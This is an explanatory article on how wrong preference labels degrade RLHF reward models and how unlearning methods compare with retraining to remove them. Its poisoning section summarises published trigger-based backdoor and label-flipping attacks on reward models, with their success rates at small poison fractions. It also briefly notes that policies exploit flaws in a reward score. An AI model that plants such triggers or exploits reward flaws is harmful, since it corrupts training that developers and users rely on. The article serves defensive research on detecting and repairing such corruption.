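# Removing corrupted preference labels from reward models: can unlearning match retraining?

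## What is a reward model, and how do wrong labels get into it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should reflect how much people would prefer that answer. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in place of human judges because training a chatbot by trial and error requires judging far more answers than people could read. The company collects a limited set of human judgements, trains a reward model on them, and then uses the model's scores to train the chatbot. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If some of the human judgements are wrong, the reward model learns the errors, and the chatbot's training then rewards the wrong answers.

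### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text, and hired about 40 contractors to provide the human feedback.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

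Reward modelling comes second. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Every ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label marking which one the contractor preferred. Nine answers give 36 pairs. To make the reward model, OpenAI took a copy of the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which picks words, and trained the rest to output a number.

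In the third stage, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A penalty keeps the policy close to the original fine-tuned model, because optimizing the score without limit leads the policy to exploit the score's flaws.

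OpenAI's labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model trained with this recipe, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) still describes the same three stages as the standard pipeline. It also surveys newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), that train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Wrong labels can harm these methods too, but these methods have no separate reward model to repair.

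### From comparisons to scores

People supply comparisons and the reward model has to produce scores. The bridge between the two is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, shows that writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

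P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Add ten points to every answer and no prediction changes. The margin of a pair is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other, and training searches for the scores that make the average of the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −log sigmoid(margin).

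Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, and A is the better answer. With the correct label, the margin is 1, the model gives that label a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator clicked the wrong button, the margin is −1, the probability is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label moves the scores. Its size is one minus the probability the model gave the label, or 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the wrong one. On this pair, a wrong label therefore moves the scores in the wrong direction 2.7 times as strongly as a correct label moves them in the right one. Lambert writes that developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, so a wrong label normally has this effect only once.

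One mistake in a ranking can create several wrong labels. If a contractor ranks the best of nine answers last, all eight preference pairs that include that answer get the wrong label.

A surprising label can reflect honest disagreement rather than an error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if response A's reward exceeds B's by 1, about 27% of honest judges should still prefer B. In Ouyang et al., contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even after a screening test, training and detailed written instructions. A corrupted label is wrong, whether through a mistake, bias or deliberate manipulation. The loss function treats corrupted labels and honest dissent identically, so distinguishing them requires some other method.

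### Where the wrong labels come from

Annotators are the obvious source of wrong labels. Some are careless, and careful ones have habits they don't notice. Lambert lists several that pass from the data into finished models, such as preferring an answer for its opening words, its length or formatting, or because it flatters the user's opinions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online participants judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The participants agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They also mostly failed to notice when the experimenter swapped their choice for the other answer. The low agreement suggests that a second opinion is a poor way to check a single label. It doesn't mean that 44% of the labels are wrong, because the participants' judgments aren't a reliable standard and many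 of the pairs are close calls.

Unclear instructions can produce wrong labels even when annotators are careful. For potentially harmful requests, Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A label that was right under the first rule could be wrong under the second. Annotators may also misread a guideline. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that this produces systematic errors, because everyone who misreads the rule confuses the same two categories. Commercial data vendors deliver in weekly batches while the buyer is still deciding what it wants, and according to Lambert, buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. Labs normally keep their instructions private, as Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the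 book, so outsiders can rarely check any of this.

Labels can also be wrong because of poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to change a model's behaviour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists malicious label flipping, along with annotator bias and error, among the ordinary causes of noise in preference data. An attacker may also plant a trigger, a feature of the input that causes the bad behaviour, while the model looks normal on inputs without it. Poisoned data can come from paid contractors or through the feedback buttons in consumer products, because some companies train on what users click and anyone can be a user.

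These sources produce different patterns of error, from scattered mistakes to mistakes tied to one topic or trigger, and the damage depends heavily on the pattern.

### A software fault: UltraFeedback

The best-documented case of wrong preference labels discovered after release comes from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts, each with answers from several language models. OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than human annotators, rated each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a critique of each answer with an overall score. Developers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used the overall score to choose the preferred answers, and trained a chatbot called Zephyr 7B Beta on the resulting labels.

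Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, later went through the dataset by hand, starting with the preferred answers that had the highest scores. It reports that GPT-4 had written highly negative critiques of some of these answers, yet their recorded score was 10, the highest possible. Argilla's staff found hundreds of such cases, reported a bug and told the Zephyr team. By the time Argilla published its account on December 1, 2023, it had narrowed the fault down to about 2,000 examples.

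The 2,000 problem examples, about 3% of the dataset if Argilla counted examples the same way both times, are a better guide to the size of the scoring bug than the number of preferred answers that changed. Wu writes that corrected ratings selected a different preferred answer in nearly half of all examples and attributes this to the bug, but Argilla's first-hand account doesn't support that reading. Instead of waiting for a repaired overall score, Argilla replaced it with the average of the four separate ratings. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* reports that the top-rated answer then differed in around 30,000 of about 63,000 examples. That number compares two scoring rules, which would pick different winners for some prompts even without a bug, particularly where the answers were close.

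Argilla then trained its own chatbot, Notus, from the same starting point as Zephyr and with nearly the same recipe. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* names the preference data as the only difference between the two. Notus won 91.42% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, against 90.60% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 against 7.34 on another, MT-Bench. Changing the preferred answer for almost half the prompts therefore barely changed the scores, and a developer who watched only the benchmarks would have had little reason to inspect the dataset. Both chatbots were trained with DPO, so the case doesn't directly show how the faulty labels would have affected a reward model.

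### Leave it, retrain it or repair it

A developer who finds wrong labels after training can leave the reward model alone, retrain it on clean data, or repair it with brief further training. Leaving it alone requires no work and may be sensible if the errors are few and harmless. Repairing it takes less computing time than retraining, if it works.

The forget set is the set of training examples that the developer has identified as corrupted and whose influence should be removed. The retain set is the rest of the training data. Retraining means starting again from the original model, which for a reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model, and training it on the retain set or on corrected labels. Unlearning means using the training data and the forget set to modify the trained model so that it behaves as if the forget set had never been in the data.

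In the UltraFeedback case, the forget set would be the 2,000 or so problem examples and the retain set would be the other 61,000. Argilla chose to retrain, using new labels for the whole dataset. Relabelling is unusually easy with preference data because each pair has only two possible labels. If one is wrong, the other is right, unless the answers are equally good. In image classification, by contrast, knowing that a photograph doesn't show a cat still leaves many possible labels.

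Most of the evidence on whether repair can match retraining comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) reports experiments with deliberately mislabelled pictures. Retraining on cleaned data consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy, and for some patterns of error, simply fine-tuning the existing model on the retain set recovered almost as much.

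Unlike an image classifier, a reward model is used to train another model, the policy, which may already have trained on the bad scores by the time anyone finds the errors. Fixing the reward model doesn't change the policy until the developer trains it again, so Liu and colleagues repair the reward model first and then fine-tune the policy.

### Privacy and error repair want different things

Researchers developed unlearning mainly for privacy law, under which a person can demand that a company delete their data. A company that has already trained a model on that data needs a way to remove it from the model. Goel and colleagues call unlearning that repairs errors "corrective unlearning" and argue that it needs different methods and tests from unlearning for privacy.

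When data are removed for privacy, they are usually correct. The goal is a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without them, and the developer accepts some loss of accuracy to get it. Some privacy methods even push a classifier's output on the forgotten examples towards an even spread over all the categories. In error repair the data are bad, so removing their influence should improve the model. Goel and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on the kind of input that the corruption affected, which should rise, and accuracy on everything else, which should not fall.

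The earlier pair, in which answer A is better but the label favours B, shows that privacy and error repair can require different results. Suppose a model that had never seen the pair would give both answers the same score. An unlearning method that brings the margin to zero then fully achieves the privacy goal. It only partly repairs the error, because the developer wants A to score higher and the reward model now orders the pair no better than chance. Conversely, a repaired model could order every affected pair correctly while still letting an outsider work out which pairs had been in the training data. That would be a failure under privacy law, but it wouldn't matter to a developer who only wants to fix labels.

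Retraining on the retain set is the gold standard for privacy by definition, because the deletion requests list exactly what must be removed. The only objection is the compute it takes. For error repair, retraining is the gold standard only if the developer has found all the wrong labels. As *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out, any corrupted examples the developer missed are still in the retain set, so the retrained model learns from them again.

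## How much damage do different kinds of wrong label do?

The harm done by wrong labels depends heavily on the noise structure, meaning the pattern the corrupted labels form, so their number alone is a poor guide. A reward model trained on a preference dataset with half its labels replaced by random guesses can still order about three quarters of benchmark pairs correctly. But researchers simulating an attack have controlled a reward model's judgement on chosen inputs by corrupting less than 1% of its training data.

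### Five patterns of error

Research on image classifiers has standard names for the main patterns. *Forget or Fine-tune?* uses four of them, and trigger-based poisoning makes a fifth.

| Noise structure | In image classification | In preference data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | Every picture has the same chance of getting a random wrong category | Every pair has the same chance of getting the reverse label, for example through a misclick |
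| Asymmetric | The chance depends on the true category: a cat becomes a dog more often than a truck | The chance depends on which answer is really better: an annotator who favours the answer shown first errs only when the second is better |
| Instance-dependent | The chance depends on the particular picture, such as a blurred one | The chance depends on the prompt and the answers: errors on close calls, or a taste for length |
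| Open-set | The picture belongs to none of the categories | Neither answer is valid, but the label still names a winner |
| Trigger-based poisoning | The wrong labels fall on pictures that share a planted feature | The wrong labels fall on prompts that share a planted feature |

Shuffling the answers removes most of the harm caused by annotators favouring the one shown first, because a reward model scores each answer separately and never receives the order in which the annotator saw them. Suppose an annotator picks the first answer without reading on 20% of pairs. If the order is random, half of those picks are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the answers' content, so the result is a 10% rate of random flips. The bias does more harm if the developer always shows, say, the newer model's answer first, because the reward model then learns to favour that model's style.

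Most real preference noise is probably instance-dependent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single error rate for every pair is unrealistic because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The paper also reports how much of five public datasets was flagged by Cleanlab, a tool that detects suspicious labels: 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP, which draws its preferences from Reddit votes.

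I would not read the two high figures as shares of wrong preference labels.

The method treats each answer as a separate sample, so HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs become 321,600 samples. A decent answer that lost to a better one can then look mislabelled. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that correctly predicted 72.6% of SHP's held-out labels. If 48% of SHP's labels were random errors, no model could predict more than 52% of them.

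Open-set noise, meaning training examples from outside the categories a model is learning, did little harm to image classifiers. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, a ten-category classifier reached 95.11% accuracy, close to that of a model trained on clean data, even though its training set included many pictures from other categories. Those pictures had arbitrary labels, but they didn't contradict the labels on the genuine ones. Preference pairs with no good answer can do more harm. If both answers are equally bad and annotators choose at random, the reward model correctly learns to score them about equally. But annotators may instead follow a habit, such as picking the longer answer, and the reward model then learns that habit.

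### Random flips shrink margins but keep the order

Let d be the true margin between answers A and B, so that honest judges prefer A with probability sigmoid(d). Now flip every label with probability h, whatever the pair. A gets the winning label if the judge preferred A and the label survived, or if the judge preferred B and the label flipped:

P(A labelled better) = (1 − h) × sigmoid(d) + h × (1 − sigmoid(d)) = (1 − 2h) × sigmoid(d) + h.

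Given enough data, training moves the reward model's margin to the value whose sigmoid equals this probability. If d = 2 and h = 0.2, honest judges prefer A 88% of the time. After the flips, the labels favour A 73% of the time, and the fitted margin is about 0.99. The flips roughly halve the margin, but the model still ranks A above B. The order is preserved for any pair as long as h is below 0.5, because the probability rises with d and equals 50% when d is zero. At h = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the order reverses.

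| True margin | Fitted margin, 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |

Large margins shrink the most. With 20% flips, no fitted margin can exceed log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, however much better one answer is. The formula also applies to each pair separately, while a reward model has to give every answer a single score. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, the formula shrinks those two margins to 0.99 each and the margin between A and C from 4 to 1.32. With single scores, the margin between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two, which would be 1.98, so training produces a compromise among the three margins.

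The main harm from random flips is that the reward model needs more labels. Flips push the label frequencies towards 50%, so telling a weak preference from no preference takes about 1 / (1 − 2h)² times as many labels, where h is the fraction flipped. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. Flips also shrink the margins, but that is not necessarily a problem. If every margin fell by half, halving the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model would lead to the same policy.

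Experiments broadly support this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 300,000 labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels a perfectly consistent judge would give. The scaling trend the paper derives still held, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that training needs more comparisons for the noise to average out.

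*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a dataset whose labels run from −3 (strong preference for one answer) to 3 (strong preference for the other). Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 84.3% to 80.4%. Replacing half lowered it to 75.7%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%, close to chance. Three of the seven possible labels favor the wrong answer, so replacing half the labels at random reverses only about a fifth of them.

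The same paper also moved labels up or down by one step. With every label shifted, accuracy was 84.6%, no worse than on clean data. A one-step error can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The damage from random flips rises steeply as the error rate nears 50%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) used DPO to train small language models on labels with controlled error rates, and measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from. Below 30% errors, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model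 at 45% errors but made it worse at 50%.

### Flips that accuracy barely registers

Wu investigated whether people or standard tests would detect flipped labels. In an experiment with 50 online participants, each person judged 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices in writing. For four of the pairs, the page where participants wrote their explanations showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. In 21% of cases, the written explanation drew on the content of the rejected answer.

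The experimenter made the swaps, so the 91% isn't an error rate for annotators. It shows that asking people to explain their choices is a weak safeguard against labels that a software fault or an attacker has reversed. The page hid the other answer, so swaps might be easier to spot on a platform that keeps both answers in view.

Wu then flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained reward models on each version, using DeBERTa-v3-base, a text-reading model with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. Wu repeated each DeBERTa run five times and each Gemma run three times, and tested every model on the same 8,552 held-out pairs with their original labels.

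Wu estimates that the average margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks the same way as the label, changed much less. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. But the clean model was only about 17 points better than chance, so the drop at 30% flips removed roughly a quarter of that advantage.

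The random-flip formula explains much of this, because it predicts that margins shrink while the order largely survives. Under the formula, a small margin halves when 25% of labels are flipped and a large one halves sooner, so 16.3% is plausible but Gemma's 32.6% is too high. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise. The 32.6% estimate also comes from a curve through only five flip rates, and a model trained for one pass may not have reached the margins that the formula describes.

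Accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. At 10% flips, DeBERTa ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 on clean labels to 0.29 at 30% flips.

Finally, Wu tested how the corrupted reward models affect best-of-N, a method in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small Google model, wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a clean reward model graded the picks. Picking with clean scores raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%.

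The result at 50% is unsurprising because labels flipped at that rate carry no information. Wu also stresses that every reward model gave higher scores as N grew, even the one trained on 50% flips, but any scorer would do that because the best of 64 scores can't be lower than the best of the first 32. The reduced gains at lower flip rates are more informative. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so smaller margins alone couldn't have reduced the gains. The flips must also have damaged the order, as expected with limited data. The size of the effect is less certain because the grader was itself a reward model trained on the same dataset.

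### Why would flipping close calls do more harm?

Wu also flipped labels selectively, training one set of reward models on data with the 30% highest-margin pairs reversed ("easy" flips) and another on data with the 30% lowest-margin pairs reversed ("hard" flips). Hard flips reduced the average margin to nearly zero in both architectures, while easy flips left it largely intact. With hard flips, DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, compared with 23% for easy flips and 20% for the same number of random flips.

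The simple model predicts the reverse, that flipping a label does more damage when the preference is obvious than when it is a close call. If a reward model scores the better answer 3 points higher, the loss on a flipped label has a slope of 0.95 with respect to the score difference, compared with 0.5 when the scores are tied. Reversing a close call also changes little, whereas reversing an obvious preference replaces a strong correct signal with a strong wrong one.

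A rough calculation shows how much the damage depends on which labels are wrong. It assumes that answers differ in a single quality, that the gaps between them follow a bell curve, and that each label affects an untrained reward model in proportion to the gap. Flipping 30% of labels at random leaves 40% of the net effect in favour of better answers that correct labels would have. Flipping the 30% with the smallest gaps leaves 86%. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps leaves −17%, so the reward model would start learning to prefer worse answers.

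When the labels are correct, close comparisons supply most of the learning signal, because a reward model has little left to learn from a pair it already orders confidently. Wu uses this to explain the result, but it doesn't account for the result because flipping the label on a confidently ordered pair makes the loss gradient large again.

The way Wu selected the pairs might explain the result. The paper describes them only as highest-margin and lowest-margin, without specifying how the margins were computed. If the margins came from a clean reward model and kept their sign, the lowest-margin pairs would mostly be ones where that model disagreed with the label. Flipping them would make the labels agree with the model and should strengthen the signal. If only the size of the margin counted, the lowest-margin pairs would be near-ties, and flipping them should do little. If the margins came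 from a weak or half-trained model, the pairs it couldn't separate may be obvious to a person, so flipping them could reverse many clear preferences. Because the selection method is unspecified, Wu's result is a reason to test near-ties separately, but not good evidence that errors on genuine near-ties are especially harmful.

Experiments on simulated robots illustrate the difference between pairs that a reward model scores as nearly equal and pairs that are nearly equal in fact. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained reward models on comparisons between short stretches of movement. In one condition, they flipped the labels on the pairs that the reward model, at that point in its training, scored most nearly equal. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, flipping 30% of the labels this way cut the final return (the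 total true reward the robot earned) to 182, compared with 473 for random flips. In the Walker task, these flips did less harm than random ones at rates up to 30%, and results for the four-legged Quadruped were mixed.

Li and colleagues also made errors more likely when the two movements were physically similar. In Walker, the return at a 40% error rate was 360, compared with 120 for random flips. In HalfCheetah it was 270, compared with 309 for random flips, a small difference given how much the runs varied. They suggest that similar movements earn similar rewards, so confusing them does less harm, which is what the simple model predicts.

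The clearest example uses a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the judge in CartPole, a task where software balances a pole. The judge got 45.8% of the labels wrong, yet the return with its labels was −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of its mistakes involved nearly identical images. Larger judges made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes did somewhat more harm than random flips at matching rates.

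These results may not carry over to language models. The main robot experiments also used a filter designed to remove random flips, so other kinds of wrong label may have done more harm partly because the filter missed them.

The damage also depends on how consistently the labels are wrong. Wu's hard flips reversed every selected pair. Annotators are more likely to guess when two responses are similar in quality, and guesses partly cancel out. Gao and colleagues simulated this kind of error by making mistakes more likely when the responses were closer in quality. At equal error rates, they found no significant difference in harm between these mistakes and random flips.

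Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give every pair its own flip probability in the random-flip formula. A model learns the wrong order from a pair whose probability is above one half, even if the average across the dataset is low. To test their proposed loss function, which corrects for flips, they reversed labels according to features such as answer length. They also trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with ordinary DPO on HH_Golden, a dataset with a wide gap between the better and worse answers. Its accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 98.9% without flips to 93.5% with 10% of labels flipped, 83.5% at 20%, 73.3% at 30% and 58.6% at 40%.

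With 30% of labels flipped, a model that learned every reversal perfectly would have scored about 70%, so Pythia had learned most of the pattern. The quality of its answers fell at a lower flip rate than its accuracy did. With 10% flipped, its win rate against the model it started from dropped from 87% to 34%. Xu and colleagues trained policies directly and did not include random flips in this comparison, so these figures can't show how much worse a patterned error is than a random one for a separate reward model.

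### Poisoning

Random errors at very low rates do almost no damage. For example, flipping 0.3% of labels at random reduces a margin of 2 to 1.98. Poisoning can do far more damage at the same rate because its wrong labels all train the model toward the same error. If a trigger never appears in honest data, every label on inputs with that trigger can be wrong even when only a tiny share of the whole dataset is corrupted.

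The main measurements date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much smaller than today's. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported nearly 100% attack success on a language-model safety task with 0.3% of labels flipped. Results varied widely by domain, and many of the other successful attacks needed 1% to 10% of labels flipped.

Baumgärtner and colleagues added poisoned pairs equal to between 1% and 5% of the original data. On HH-RLHF, the reward model then favoured the attacker's kind of answer over the originally preferred one in 88% of comparisons, up from 22%. On SHP, the share rose from 65% to 90%. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 72% on HH-RLHF and 73% on SHP. Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied trigger-based poisoning in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They found that corrupting 0.5% of the data cut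 a reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same.

Accuracy can stay steady under both a low rate of random flips and poisoning, but for different reasons. The reward model still orders most pairs correctly after a few random flips, while poisoning can leave accuracy unchanged because the test set contains few or none of the affected inputs.

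## How do the shortcuts work on preference data?

Most of the repair methods come from work on image classifiers. Their effect on preference data follows from the reward model's loss and can differ from their effect on images, because a preference pair has only two possible labels.

When a pair has a wrong label, its margin d is positive if the reward model has learned the error and negative if the model ranks the pair correctly despite the label. The model gives the wrong label a probability of 88% at d = 2 and 2% at d = −4. A good repair would bring the first margin below zero and leave the second unchanged.

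### Ascent, flipping and random labels

Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log sigmoid(d), by raising the margin d. Gradient ascent on the forget set changes the weights to increase the loss on the corrupted pairs, which lowers d. The strength of this push equals the steepness of the loss, 1 − sigmoid(d). At d = 2 it is only 0.12, because the model already fits the label and the loss is nearly flat. The push gets stronger as d falls, reaching 0.98 at d = −4, and it does not stop on its own.

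Flipping the label and training on the corrected pair also lowers d, but with strength sigmoid(d). This strength falls from 0.88 at d = 2 to 0.02 at d = −4, so the update weakens as the model moves from the wrong ranking to the correct one.

Random relabelling replaces the label with one chosen at random and trains on it. If both labels are equally likely, their gradients partly cancel, and the average update moves the margin d towards zero with strength |sigmoid(d) − ½|. This lowers the margin with strength 0.38 at d = 2, but raises it with strength 0.48 at d = −4, which weakens a ranking the model already had right.

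| Margin of the wrong pair | Ascent | Flipped label | Random label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | down 0.02 | down 0.98 | down 0.48 |
| 2 | down 0.12 | down 0.88 | down 0.38 |
| 0 | down 0.50 | down 0.50 | none |
| −2 | down 0.88 | down 0.12 | up 0.38 |
| −4 | down 0.98 | down 0.02 | up 0.48 |

These differences add up over a training run. Suppose each unit of training moves the margin by exactly the strength in the table. Flipping then takes 2.9 units to bring d from 2 to 0, and ascent takes 8.4. Going from 0 to −4 takes another 5.0 units with ascent and another 57.6 with flipping. After scattered random flips, the reward model still orders most of the affected pairs correctly. Ascent pushes these pairs hardest, so most of its push goes to pairs that were already in the right order.

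The usual safeguard is a very low learning rate. *Forget or Fine-tune?* used 0.0001 for ascent and 0.013 for its other methods, because the loss has no upper limit and ascent at a normal rate could diverge within a few steps. When the model has learned an error well, the gradient is already small, and the lower rate makes each step 130 times smaller than it would be at 0.013.

*A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that when ascent goes too far, it often leaves a language model producing uniform, low-quality text. One remedy the survey describes is to train on the retain set at the same time. Another is negative preference optimization (NPO), which multiplies the ascent push by a factor that shrinks as the model's probability for the unwanted output falls. For a preference pair that starts at d = 2, with NPO's main setting at 1, the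 push starts at 0.12, the same as with plain ascent, but drops to 0.04 by d = −4. NPO therefore keeps ascent from running away, but it doesn't speed up the slow start.

### When does a wrong label reveal the right one?

Preference data has only two possible labels, which makes flipping possible and changes what random relabelling does. *Forget or Fine-tune?* draws the new label from all categories, including the old one, while *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) requires it to differ from the old one. With ten picture categories the distinction hardly matters, since the new label is correct 10% of the time under the first rule and 11% under the second. With preference pairs, the first rule pulls the margin towards zero, while the second always flips the label. Results for "random labelling" on pictures are therefore a poor guide to preference data unless the rule is clear.

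How often the developer draws random labels also matters. If the developer draws one label per pair and keeps it for the whole run, about half of the mislabeled pairs will still have the same wrong label.

Flipping is a mistake in three situations. If the two answers are equally good, neither label is right and the margin should be zero. Random relabelling and training with a label of one half are both correct here. If neither answer is valid, for instance because the prompt was garbled, the pair contains no useful preference and the developer should delete it. And if the developer distrusts a source without checking each label, some of its labels will be right. An annotator who clicked at random was right about half the time, so flipping all their labels leaves about as many errors as before.

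Flipping a wrong label, where possible, corrects more of the error than deleting it. Suppose 100 honest judges would split 80 to 20 in favour of answer A, but a software fault records 50 of the votes for A as votes for B. The dataset then has 30 votes for A and 70 for B, and a reward model that fits it scores A below B by log(70/30), or 0.85. Deleting the 50 wrong votes leaves 30 to 20, which puts A ahead by 0.41. Flipping them instead restores the 80 to 20 split and puts A ahead by 1.39.

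Deletion falls short because the fault affected only votes for A. If it had affected all 80, deletion would leave only the 20 uncorrupted votes for B, and even a model retrained from scratch would learn the wrong order. Exact retraining on the retain set is therefore a poor target for one-sided errors, and retraining on corrected labels is a better one.

The 20 honest votes for B have to stay as they are, because flipping every label that disagrees with the majority would turn an 80 to 20 split into a unanimous vote and make the reward model far too confident.

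### Fine-tuning on the retain set

The simplest shortcut leaves out the mislabeled pair and continues ordinary training on the rest. The pair's margin then changes only because training on the other pairs updates the same weights.

A linear reward model shows how. Let an answer's score be a weighted sum of its features, with weights w. Let x be the features of the answer labelled better minus the features of the other, so that d = w · x. One training step on a retained pair, with feature difference x′ and margin d′, changes the wrong pair's margin by

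learning rate × (1 − sigmoid(d′)) × (x · x′).

If a clean pair shows the opposite preference between similar answers, x · x′ is negative and d falls. If the two pairs have no features in common, x · x′ is zero and d does not change. Fine-tuning should therefore work for errors that many clean pairs contradict, such as scattered misclicks. It should fail for a trigger that appears only in the forget set, because no clean pair involves the trigger's weight.

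The first step of fine-tuning on the retain set can be the same as the first step of gradient ascent on the forget set. When training has fully converged, the gradients of all the pairs add up to zero, so the retain-set gradient is equal and opposite to the forget-set gradient. A step that lowers the retain-set loss therefore also raises the forget-set loss. The two methods diverge after that, because fine-tuning settles at the minimum of the retain-set loss while ascent keeps raising the forget-set loss.

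For a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the retain-set loss has a single lowest point, so fine-tuning for long enough gives exactly the retrained model. A neural network has many low points, and a short fine-tune may end at one that still fits the wrong labels. Fan and colleagues found something like this with correctly labelled pictures. After they fine-tuned an image classifier on all but a tenth of its training set, it still classified 99.4% of the removed pictures correctly, compared with 94.8% for a retrained model. Reward models usually train for a single pass, so they should memorise less, but their gradients also won't add up to exactly zero.

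*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* introduces RELOAD, a method for unlearning data that the developer has already deleted. RELOAD stores the total gradient at the end of training, then subtracts the retain set's gradient to get the forget set's gradient. It takes one ascent step with that gradient, reinitializes some of the weights and fine-tunes on the retain set. Someone repairing wrong labels normally still has them, so working without the forget set matters less here than it does for privacy.

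### Choosing which weights to change

Several methods try to limit the side effects by changing only the weights most involved in the error.

SalUn (saliency unlearning) first computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set for every weight. It then freezes the weights whose gradients are smaller than the median, so only about half can change. Finally, it trains on the forget set with random new labels and on the retain set with its existing ones. Each new label must differ from the old one, and a preference pair has only two possible labels, so SalUn flips every label in the forget set. On preference pairs, it therefore amounts to fine-tuning about half the weights on corrected data.

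*Forget or Fine-tune?* describes SalUn differently, as gradient ascent for the selected weights and ordinary retain-set training for the others. It also groups SalUn with the relabelling methods, which fits the original version better. The two versions would behave very differently on preference data, because the gradient from relabelling shrinks as training proceeds, while the gradient from ascent grows.

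SalUn's choice of weights also has a weakness, because every pair's gradient includes the factor 1 − sigmoid(d). A wrong pair at d = −4 therefore counts eight times as much as one at d = 2, so in a mixed forget set, the errors that the reward model never learned largely determine which weights SalUn may change. RELOAD uses nearly the opposite rule. It resets weights whose forget-set gradient is small relative to the total gradient, on the argument that a small gradient means the weight already fits those examples. This rule suits well-learned errors better, but a weight can also have a small gradient because it is unrelated to the pair. Computing the gradient of d, without the loss, would avoid both problems.

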